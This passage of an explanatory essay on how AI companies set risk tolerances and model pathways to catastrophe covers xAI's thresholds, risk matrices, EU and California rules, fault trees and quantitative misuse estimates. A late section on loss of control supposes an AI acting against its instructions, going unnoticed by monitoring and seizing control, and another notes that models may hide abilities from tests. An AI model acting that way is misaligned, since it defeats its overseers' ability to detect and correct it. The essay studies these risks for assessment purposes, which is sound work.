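| WMDP-Cyber (multiple-choice questions on hacking) | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 |

These examples were strict. On four of the six tests, existing models had already scored above the threshold, so a competitive new version of Grok could presumably pass only if its safeguards kept it from answering.

The framework that xAI (2025) published in August omitted all six thresholds, along with four others on a model's values, such as power-seeking. xAI had called the numbers in its draft examples and had written the draft for models it was not yet developing. But Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

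xAI kept one limit and added another. The old one requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The new one requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In Campos and colleagues' terms, this is a control indicator. Stelling and colleagues write that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, though the 1-in-20 limit looks very much like one.

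The August framework also describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which xAI's models should withhold help, including planning an attack and getting around controls on supplies. Stelling and colleagues consider this the best risk model in any company's framework, but xAI doesn't connect it to the limit. If each restricted question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of being answered, someone who asked 20 of them would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. That could be harmless or disastrous, depending on which steps the person was stuck on and how many answers they needed. Without estimates of both, nobody can say whether the 1 in 20 limit keeps the risk of 100 deaths low or barely reduces it.

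Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch is harsher in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, calling the thresholds nearly meaningless because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. He also complains that xAI didn't disclose whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit.

In SaferAI's later study, which covers the August framework, xAI's tolerance score is 13%. Meta has the highest score of the twelve companies at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16%, and almost all the others are below 10%. The missing thresholds are unlikely to explain xAI's fall from 57%, because most of them were risk indicators, which the rubric scores separately. The passage about 100 deaths and $1 billion is practically identical in both documents.

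The graders seem to have changed their minds about how much credit a stated risk tolerance deserves. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for defining a tolerance in words, noting that it had none for loss of control. They also found that no company expressed its tolerance as a probability times a severity. Under the July weights, scores of 50, 0 and 0 give a total of 13%. SaferAI may have reworded the criteria, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Still, even a criterion as concrete as "states a number" seems to have produced very different scores for nearly the same text.

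xAI has revised its framework at least twice since. In December 2025, xAI (2025) brought catastrophic risk as California defines it into the framework's scope, and in June 2026, xAI (2026) cited the EU code of practice. The company has also changed one of its tests. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it now measures deception on a modified version of MASK, so a score on the new version may not be comparable with the August limit, or with earlier models' results.

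### Grading likelihood against severity

A company that doesn't want to commit to exact probabilities can use a risk matrix, one of the two evaluation techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommend. An assessor places each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, then reads off the grade where the two bands meet. Some AI companies already do something similar. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability.

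In his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that a risk matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and can give a smaller risk a higher grade than a larger one.

| Likelihood per year | Under 100 deaths | 100 to 10,000 deaths | Over 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
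| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose Larch creates two risks. The first, graded low, is a 0.9% chance per year of an outbreak that kills 9,000 people, or 81 expected deaths a year. The second, graded medium, is a 1.1% chance per year of a chemical attack that kills 110 people, or about 1.2 expected deaths a year. The outbreak has 67 times the expected harm but gets the lower grade because its likelihood falls just below a boundary. If the company's tolerance were "no risks above low", it would fix the chemical risk and accept the outbreak.

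Narrower bands would make such mistakes smaller but wouldn't eliminate them. In the middle cell alone, expected deaths range from 1 a year (a 1% chance of 100 deaths) to 1,000 a year (a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths). The last column is worse because it has no upper limit. A 0.5% chance of 20,000 deaths and a 0.5% chance of human extinction are both rated medium.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when likely harms tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, and can then rank risks less accurately than chance. This is a serious problem for catastrophic AI risk, where assessors have to compare fairly common harms such as fraud with very rare ones such as an engineered pandemic. A matrix may still help a team decide which risks to study first, especially if nobody can estimate the probabilities to within a factor of ten, but I would be much less comfortable using one to decide whether a system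 passes the assessment.

### What the law requires

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the AI Act's code of practice to show that they comply with the act. Measure 4.1 of the code covers risk acceptance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises it as a duty to set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risks from such models. Developers must also justify the thresholds and explain how they guide decisions.

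This requires less than a risk tolerance would, though the two sound similar. The code lets developers define the tiers by what a model can do and makes risk estimates optional. A developer could therefore comply by setting a well-chosen capability threshold, without stating what probability of harm it accepts.

Other parts of the code come closer to pathway analysis. Measure 3.3 requires developers to model each systemic risk using at least state-of-the-art methods, starting from scenarios of how the harm could happen. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. But they may express this estimate as a word such as "moderate" or as a position in a matrix, which is the kind of grading Cox criticised.

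The code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. That is a high standard, but the glossary doesn't identify any method that meets it. Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that experts still disagreed about which methods do, which suggests that nobody had settled the question in the code's first months. A developer who modelled a risk with a detailed event tree and one who held a workshop and drew a simple causal diagram could probably both argue that they had complied.

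California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. A large developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those safeguards before deployment. The statute defines how severe a catastrophic risk must be, but it doesn't set a maximum probability or require the developer to choose one.

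### Can a company set its own pass mark?

Many companies that appear to state a risk tolerance use terms too vague to check. Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe", as Stelling and colleagues point out. OpenAI does define severe harm, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't state how likely such harm may be before it would hold back a model. A 0.01% chance and a 10% chance of thousands of deaths would presumably call for different decisions, but OpenAI's definition doesn't distinguish between them.

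Even a precise limit may be a poor one if the company bound by it also chooses it. A developer has commercial reasons to set the limit just above the risk of its next model, or to measure risk in a way that makes its own contribution look small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two baselines for measuring risk in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or count only the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the tools people already have.

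Marginal risk is the fairer measure of what one model changes. A company that held back a model while a rival offered the same abilities to everyone might prevent very little harm. But the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many increases add up even though each is too small to cross a threshold. If twenty models each raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, every developer could call its own contribution negligible while the total rose by two points. Measuring from a fixed starting point would show this total increase, which a tolerance for marginal risk would miss. However, the Forum objects that a fixed starting point could put careful developers at a disadvantage and ignores changes unrelated to AI.

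In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks, none later than March 2025. They found that no company stated how much risk it would accept once its safeguards were in place, and that none had a process for assigning probabilities to its risks. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, but they wrote in their own names.

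Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list the dangers they can foresee and then act as if the list were complete. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. They reply that a good estimate putting the risk below some low figure would justify leaving it out, but ignorance does not. They also criticise companies for treating a test result as the most a model can do. A test gives only a lower bound, because the testers may have missed an ability or the model may have hidden it. They want each company to estimate the chance that its tests miss something and the chance of a catastrophe by a route nobody has thought of.

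The same gap weakens any pass mark based on tests. xAI wrote in its draft that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's scores stay within the thresholds. Collman and colleagues point out that this makes good scores necessary but not sufficient. A model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way the tests don't cover.

Collman and colleagues believe that an honest estimate would show the total risk to be unacceptably high, and that this is why companies avoid making one. Their objection has force even for a reader who doesn't share that belief, because a company that expects the risk to be tiny could give a number and let others check its reasoning.

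An obvious objection to a numerical risk tolerance is that it implies more knowledge of the risk than anyone has. Estimates in nuclear engineering often draw on long records of how often parts fail, while the Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates for AI usually come from consulting experts. If honest estimates for a model run from 0.01% to 1%, a company with a tolerance of 0.1% can choose an estimate that passes, and the tolerance would make that guess look rigorous. Collman and colleagues answer that even a rough guess is better than none, because a 20% chance of disaster should lead to very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. I agree, provided that the company publishes the range along with its best guess and counts the model as failing if the top of the range exceeds the tolerance.

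A stated tolerance also helps even if nobody can yet measure risk well enough to enforce it, because, as Stelling and colleagues argue, outsiders can see when a company loosens it. For example, anyone could compare xAI's August framework with its February draft and see which numerical thresholds xAI had removed. Had xAI promised only to avoid "severe" risks, it could have changed its standards without changing the text. xAI removed the thresholds even though the change was public. SB 53 now adds some pressure by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

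The same law may discourage companies from writing down a number. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The state could test a promise to keep risk below 1% a year much more easily than a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vaguer wording unless the law required a number from everyone.

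## How does pathway analysis trace a model to a catastrophe?

Larch's developer could work out that its safeguards had to stop 90% of attacks only because experts had estimated how many criminal groups would attempt one and how often each would succeed. Pathway analysis is a way to produce such estimates, and Touzet and colleagues insist that the analysis needs scenarios as well as numbers. They draw on a 1981 definition by the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, in which describing a risk means saying what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

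In one of Chin's diagrams, a malicious person uses a biological design tool to design, produce and release a biological agent, which causes mass harm. An assessor can see from this that a safeguard could limit the tool or make the resulting outbreak less severe. But Chin gives no probabilities, and an assessor can't tell from the scenario alone which of the two deserves more money.

Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on open problems grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, warn that people who estimate risk without a scenario tend to quantify what they can measure instead of what matters causally.

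### Fault trees, event trees and bow ties

Engineers have standard ways to diagram a scenario so they can attach numbers to it. Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely she is to miss a morning meeting because she missed her train.

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. The commuter misses the train if she oversleeps or if her bus to the station runs late, so an OR gate joins these two causes. She has two alarm clocks and oversleeps only if both fail, so an AND gate joins the clocks. If each clock fails on 1 morning in 50, independently of the other, both fail on 1 morning in 2,500. If the bus is late on 1 morning in 50, then:

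chance of missing the train = 1 − (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.0204

An event tree starts from a trigger and branches forwards. Once the commuter has missed her train, there is a 70% chance that the next one gets her to the meeting in time. If it doesn't, there is an 80% chance that she can join by phone. She misses the meeting only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

A bow tie joins the two trees at the missed train and places each safeguard on the line it interrupts. The second alarm clock is on the left because it makes a missed train less likely, and the phone is on the right because it limits the damage afterwards. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sides gives 0.0204 × 0.06, or about 1 morning in 800.

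This calculation holds only if the clocks fail independently. If both plug into the wall and there is a power cut one night in 100, the commuter oversleeps on slightly more than 1 morning in 100, not 1 in 2,500. A frontier model can link the steps of an attack in the same way, because a model that is good at one step is often good at the others. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models still assume independence. One reason is that the number of possible dependencies between quantities grows quickly. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

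### Choosing scenarios and breaking them into steps

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step procedure for turning scenarios into numerical risk estimates. They developed it at SaferAI and have applied it mainly to cyberattacks. They calculate risk as the product of three quantities: how often someone starts the chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does.

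Murray and colleagues first choose which scenarios to model. They describe each attack by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Actors range from hobbyists to the most capable states, and targets include sectors such as healthcare and finance. These categories produce 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded military network, and favour those that have been common in the past. They also include attacks in which AI would make the attacker more capable, allow more attacks or make a new kind of attack possible.

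Past attacks may be a poor guide to catastrophes, which are by definition rare. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection could miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but they expect these to make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that many such methods may produce a lower bound on risk, because they add up only the scenarios that someone chose to model. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, if it exceeds the risk tolerance, but it can't show that the model is safe.

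In the second step, the assessor breaks each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. For misuse, these are the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success at each stage of an attempt, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Murray and colleagues separate actors from attempts because AI could affect them differently. It might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster.

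Deciding how finely to divide an attack is hard. Narrow stages are easier to match to a particular test, and they make it clearer where an attacker gets stuck. But someone who knows how often state hackers break into networks can estimate that directly, whereas a list of every way in will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate different stages, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert can reasonably estimate each stage, and they leave out stages that an attacker could skip.

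### An extortion example

Suppose Larch's developer wants to know how much the model would increase extortion by a certain kind of criminal group. Five such groups each attempt ten attacks a year. An attack has four stages, and each probability in the table assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 100 |
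| Getting into a company's systems | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaching data worth a ransom | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Taking the data unnoticed | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Getting paid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Successes per year | 1.5 | 6 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $3 million | $12 million |

The column without AI is the baseline. In their third step, Murray and colleagues build it from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and ask a specialist to review it. In one check, they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. The baseline will become harder to observe as more criminals use AI, because there will be fewer attacks without AI to count.

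The fourth step is to choose evidence about how much the model helps. The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. But these studies are expensive, and each applies to one model that a newer one may soon replace. Murray and colleagues therefore rely on benchmarks, which are cheap to run on every new model. They look for benchmarks that researchers respect and whose tasks resemble a stage of the attack. They also look for ones on which the best models still score well below the maximum, because a benchmark that every new model nearly completes can't show which of them is more dangerous.

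In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the scenario. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but none harder, and estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed at a given stage. For taking data unnoticed, the estimates might be 0.3, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7. Larch can solve the fourth task but not the fifth, so its figure is 0.6. The developer could use the same estimates for its next model without consulting the experts again.

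The experts follow a version of the Delphi technique in which they discuss their first answers as a group. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. This can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. To save effort, Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for stages where attackers already succeed more than 85% of the time, since a model could add little there. They have also tried using language models in place of experts, though how far to trust those estimates remains a separate question.

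Expected damage and the chance of a successful attack can give very different impressions of the same result. Without AI, the chance of at least one successful extortion in a year is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%. With Larch, it is 1 − 0.94^100, or 99.8%. A company that reported only this chance could say it had risen by about a quarter, although expected damage had quadrupled.

### Combining uncertain estimates

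The table uses a single number for each estimate, but the experts gave ranges. Murray and colleagues' sixth step carries those ranges through the calculation, so the final answer is also a range.

They represent an expert's view of a probability with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how plausible the expert finds each value. Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and its height at a probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). For example, if a person with no initial opinion watches ten attempts and six succeed, their updated view is a Beta distribution with a = 7 and b = 5. It peaks at 0.6, and 90% of it lies between 0.35 and 0.80. An expert who is surer of the same best guess gets a narrower curve, as if they had watched more attempts.

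Money and numbers of attacks can exceed 1, so for these Murray and colleagues use a stretched version of the Beta distribution, called PERT. Its average depends on the lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If damage per success is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $9 million, the average is (1 + 4 × 2 + 9) / 6 = $3 million. The average is higher than the most likely value because losses can go much further above that value than below it.

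Monte Carlo simulation combines the curves by drawing a random value from each, calculating the yearly damage, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose everything in the table is certain except the third stage and the damage per success. One draw might give 0.45 and $4 million, for yearly damage of $18 million, and the next might give 0.7 and $1.5 million, for $10.5 million. After enough draws, the assessor can read off the average, or the amount that yearly damage exceeds in only 5% of draws. With the two curves above, the average is about $17.5 million, compared with $12 million in the table. In each draw, Murray and colleagues take all the values from the same expert, so that they don't mix one person's optimism about one stage with another's pessimism about the next.

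The simulation still leaves out some important connections. Murray and colleagues don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though they acknowledge that easier attacks would probably attract more people. They also set the chance of success by any route outside the model to zero.

How the method treats rare, extreme losses matters more for catastrophes. Suppose 1 successful extortion in 10,000 set off a chain of failures that cost $1 billion. Larch would raise the yearly chance of such a disaster from 0.015% to 0.06%, but the disaster would add only $0.6 million to an expected damage of $12 million, so anyone who looked at the total would hardly notice it. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk when a few huge losses dominate, and they recommend modelling these extremes separately.

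### Which step should a safeguard target?

In the extortion example, Larch doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of taking the data unnoticed. Reversing either change would halve the expected damage to $6 million, and reversing both would bring it back to $3 million.

Training Larch to refuse help with getting into a company's systems would achieve nothing, because the groups do that just as well without it. The developer should instead target what Larch adds, either at the third stage or in how fast the groups can launch attacks, for example by closing suspicious accounts. Others can reduce the damage at stages where Larch makes no difference. It would also fall to $6 million if half as many victims paid.

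Safeguards rarely work every time. Suppose Larch refuses 80% of requests for help with the third stage. The chance of success at that stage is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the expected damage is $7.2 million. Repeated requests weaken this safeguard, as they do xAI's 1-in-20 limit. If each group asks three times and the responses are independent, it has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of getting help. The expected damage rises to about $8.9 million, so more than a third of the refusals' benefit is lost.

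The developer can also use the model to see where further research would be most useful. If most of the spread in the result comes from the range for damage per success, the developer would learn more from studying past losses than from running another hacking test. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for the estimates that experts disagree about most and that most affect the total.

### Searching more widely

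Murray and colleagues' calculation is useful once somebody has thought of the right scenario. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, put more effort into finding scenarios in the first place. They start from a taxonomy of an AI system's aspects, which has four broad categories:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows about a subject, such as biology or psychology.
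- Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act, such as access to a company's servers.
- Impact domains are where harm would occur: individuals, society or the biosphere.

Each category divides into narrower groups and eventually into specific hazards. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, keeps the others fixed and asks what would become possible if that aspect reached the highest level plausible for this system. For example, an assessor might keep Larch's abilities fixed but suppose that a customer lets it change hospital records without approval. A system that was fairly harmless when it could only answer questions might now be dangerous. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask about harm from both competence and incompetence. Larch could damage the records by carrying out someone's plan very well or by misunderstanding an ordinary request.

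From there, the assessor traces pathways forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm. This resembles using an event tree and a fault tree together, though Wisakanto and colleagues also consider how a harm might grow as it spreads through society. The assessor then assigns each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

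The bands are wide, often spanning a factor of ten, so they are open to some of Cox's objections to risk matrices. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision in return for wider coverage, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems sensible early in an assessment, when overlooking a pathway is a worse mistake than misjudging its probability by a factor of three. Murray and colleagues object that the approach can generate an overwhelming number of scenarios. An assessor could spend so long on the list that no pathway gets careful study.

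### Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

A regulator may already know which outcome it wants to prevent and only want to know whether a model makes it too likely. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network for this. The network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact, such as how persuasive a model's messages are, and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Defences can also be nodes.

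Suppose a regulator wants to restrict any model that would raise yearly losses from online fraud by more than $1 billion. Experts think there is a 20% chance that Larch can write fraudulent messages as convincing as a skilled criminal's. If it can, they put the chance of crossing the threshold at 50%, and if it can't, at 5%. The overall chance is:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

Larch then passes a test that a model with this skill passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Larch has the skill is now:

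(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

The chance of crossing the threshold rises from 14% to 24%. With an ordinary capability threshold, the developer would have recorded only whether Larch passed or failed. The network shows how much closer the result brings Larch to the limit, and the regulator can update the network again when new fraud reports or better filters appear.

Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it came from a number of observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. For instance, the Beta distribution in the extortion example treats the expert's opinion as if it came from ten attempts, six of them successful. If investigators later studied ten real attempts and found two successes, the distribution's average would fall from 0.58 to 0.41, and it would move less if the expert had been more confident.

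Large networks require many probabilities that are hard to estimate. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no facts can need 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination, and there is little data for most of them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they are hard to use for modeling a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions.

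The mathematics of these methods overlaps, and Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates. The choice between methods depends more on the decision being made. A developer that has just built a new kind of system should probably begin with Wisakanto and colleagues' taxonomy, because it may not yet know what could go wrong. Murray and colleagues' detailed stages are more useful for deciding where to put a safeguard, since they show what the model adds at each point. Jackson and colleagues' network fits best when a regulator has set a limit and new evidence keeps arriving.

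Assessors can also run several models of the same risk. One might estimate yearly damage at $5 million and another at $50 million, yet in both, closing accounts might help more than extra refusal training. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper treats such agreement as useful even when the totals differ. The agreement would help the developer choose a safeguard, but it wouldn't show whether Larch was within the developer's risk tolerance.

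### What companies do in practice

Companies call most of this work threat modelling, and their thresholds depend on it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defines a capability threshold as one based on abilities relevant to a threat scenario, so someone has to describe the scenario before deciding which abilities matter. An outcome-based threshold is defined by the threat scenarios themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that most company frameworks describe a systematic process for identifying extreme cyber risks, and that some distinguish deliberate misuse from unintended hazards. But in 2025 the Forum listed better threat modelling among its members' unfinished work.

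Meta has published some of the clearest scenarios. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, the company started from catastrophic outcomes and developed threat scenarios for each. Its cyber section, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, covers three outcomes:

| Outcome | What the model would have to do in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Compromise of a well-protected corporate network | Automate the whole attack, far more cheaply than criminals can buy it or very quickly |
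| Exploitation of unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software | Find and exploit flaws that would take human experts a month or more to discover |
| Widespread economic damage from scams | Run long scams from start to finish, far more cheaply than criminals can buy them |

For each scenario, Meta named the abilities a model would need. These give testers something definite to look for, but the scenarios don't include the number of attackers, the chance of success or the expected damage.

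Jackson and colleagues worry that such extreme scenarios distract from gradual changes in ordinary crime. Larch, for example, quadruples the damage from extortion without automating any attack from start to finish, so it wouldn't match Meta's first scenario. If the example had 5,000 groups instead of five, Larch would raise yearly losses from $3 billion to $12 billion. California's definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't cover this increase either, because it counts the damage from a single incident.

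Meta has since replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The company now distinguishes state from non-state attackers and high-skill from low-skill ones. It also holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and designs tests for any that turn up. Meta assesses each model before and after adding safeguards, and the second assessment is usually another threat modelling exercise.

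Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that a model reaches the "high risk" threshold if it could substantially contribute to any one of the scenarios. Unlike with SaferAI's averages, a harmless result in biology can't offset a dangerous one in hacking. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the model high risk without safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute to its scenarios. After checking that refusals and other safeguards still worked, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

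This pathway analysis produces a category, so the rating, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, includes no probability. A reader also has to trust Meta's judgement of what counts as a substantial contribution, and two Meta executives assign the initial risk level.

Even so, Meta's earlier framework scored highest for risk modelling when Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks in 2025. It received 41% and xAI's received 31%, while the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Some of the low scores may reflect caution as well as a lack of analysis, since a company has good reason to leave a detailed pathway to a biological attack out of a public framework.

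### When no attacker starts the chain

Loss of control is a new domain in Meta's framework, and it fits the method less well than misuse does. In a misuse pathway, a person wants to cause harm and the model helps at certain steps. Chin distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI even if no person wants to cause harm. In a sudden loss of control, a very capable AI carries out a harmful plan of its own. In a gradual one, many systems and people interact, nobody intends the outcome, and human influence shrinks as society comes to depend on AI.

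The pathways also differ in where safeguards are useful. A biological attack requires several steps in the physical world, so a developer can restrict the model and others can still limit an outbreak. Chin places the safeguards against a sudden takeover mainly at the start, for example by halting development when models come close to automating AI research, because little might stop a superintelligent system later. For gradual loss of control, the safeguards come mainly later, in managing how society uses capable models, because people want the models that start the process.

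Scenario builders have less source material for loss of control than for cyberattacks. Chin takes his pathway for a sudden takeover from a work of fiction, and he notes that people who worry about this risk usually argue that it would follow from building a superintelligence, without describing each step. In cybersecurity, assessors can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for loss of control. An engineer drawing a fault tree can list the ways a pump might fail, but Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system could find a path to failure that nobody had drawn.

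Murray and colleagues hope to extend their method to loss of control but note that it has no ordinary baseline, since the AI itself is the source of the danger. There are also no criminal groups to count, but an assessor could instead count how often Larch works unsupervised with access to something important. In the later steps, Larch would act against its instructions, monitoring would miss it, and Larch would do serious damage before anyone intervened.

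Multiplying these numbers would be especially risky because copies of a model, like the commuter's two clocks, are not independent. Suppose Larch does a million unsupervised tasks a year and misbehaves in one of them on average. That could mean one isolated incident in a typical year, which the monitoring team would have a fair chance of containing. It could also mean a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that some unusual circumstance leads 1,000 copies to misbehave at once. Both cases average one incident a year, but only the second is likely to overwhelm the team.

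## How good is the evidence behind a pathway estimate?

In the extortion example, Larch raised expected damage from $3 million to $12 million a year, but that result was calculated from invented figures. An assessor of a real model needs evidence instead. Tests of the model can provide some of it, and most of the rest has to come from the judgement of experts or, more recently, of other AI models.

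### What a test shows about one step

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that AI companies use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities.

| Type | Question | Example for Larch | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Is the model no more capable than one that experts already consider safe? | Compare its biology scores with those of an older model | Days |
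| Bottleneck | Does it have an ability whose absence now stops attackers? | Check whether it can help a novice with the step where novices usually fail | Days to a couple of weeks |
| Threat simulation | Does it help people, or the model alone, get through a large part of an attack? | Have novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the attack, with and without Larch | Too costly to repeat for every model |

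A relative assessment is quick because it relies on an earlier one. If Larch scores below a model that experts have judged safe, they can pass Larch without working out how an attack would happen. But a mistake about the first model carries over to every later model compared with it. The comparison can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that has learned to operate a computer might get the same biology score as its predecessor and still be more useful to an attacker.

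A bottleneck assessment can give much stronger evidence of safety if it tests the right bottleneck. Suppose an attack needs four steps, and a novice without help succeeds at one of them once in a thousand tries. If Larch can't help with that step, the novice's chance of completing the attack is at most 1 in 1,000, however much Larch helps with the other three. If Larch can help with that step, the result is much weaker evidence of danger, because another step might still stop the novice.

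The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways this reasoning can fail. Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so a model could fail the test and still help an attacker in another way. A model that fails today might pass with better tools, and an attacker could combine two models whose weaknesses don't overlap. Testers also need a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a refusal can look the same as an inability to answer.

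A threat simulation doesn't depend on anyone having found the bottleneck, and the Forum considers it the most direct measure of risk that is widely available. But the organisers have to give participants a clear goal, a place to work and materials, which removes some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, so an assessor can't treat the study's success rate as that of a real attack. The difference in success rates between the groups with and without the model is a somewhat safer guide.

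### A trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in biology. They gave some of the 153 novices access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others only the internet. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the model group. The trial is good evidence against a jump from 7% to 30%, but it is still compatible with a doubling to 13%.

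Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that the models also multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped slightly with individual tasks, even though hardly anyone finished the whole sequence, or they may not have helped at all.

That range becomes enormous when an assessor multiplies several steps together. Suppose a pathway has four such tasks and a novice with only the internet has a 30% chance at each:

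| Effect of the model on each task | Chance at each task | Chance of completing all four |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 30% | 0.8% |
| × 0.74 | 22% | 0.2% |
| × 1.4 | 42% | 3.1% |
| × 2.62 | 79% | 38% |

An assessor could defend almost any conclusion from the estimate for single tasks alone. The result for the whole sequence is more useful here, because testing the whole sequence would probably have revealed an effect as large as the one in the last row.

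The trial covers only part of a pathway. It can't show how many people would attempt an attack, whether anyone would notice them, or how many people would die. Its participants presumably also differed from an attacker willing to keep trying for years.

This evidence is also becoming out of date. Newer models probably help more, but one trial with one generation of models can't show how fast the effect is growing. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies occasionally to learn about AI models in general, not for every release.

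The result is still a useful warning about written tests. By mid-2025, models had exceeded xAI's draft thresholds on several tests of biological knowledge. Someone relying on those scores alone would probably have expected a larger difference between the two groups.

### Why a dangerous ability may change little

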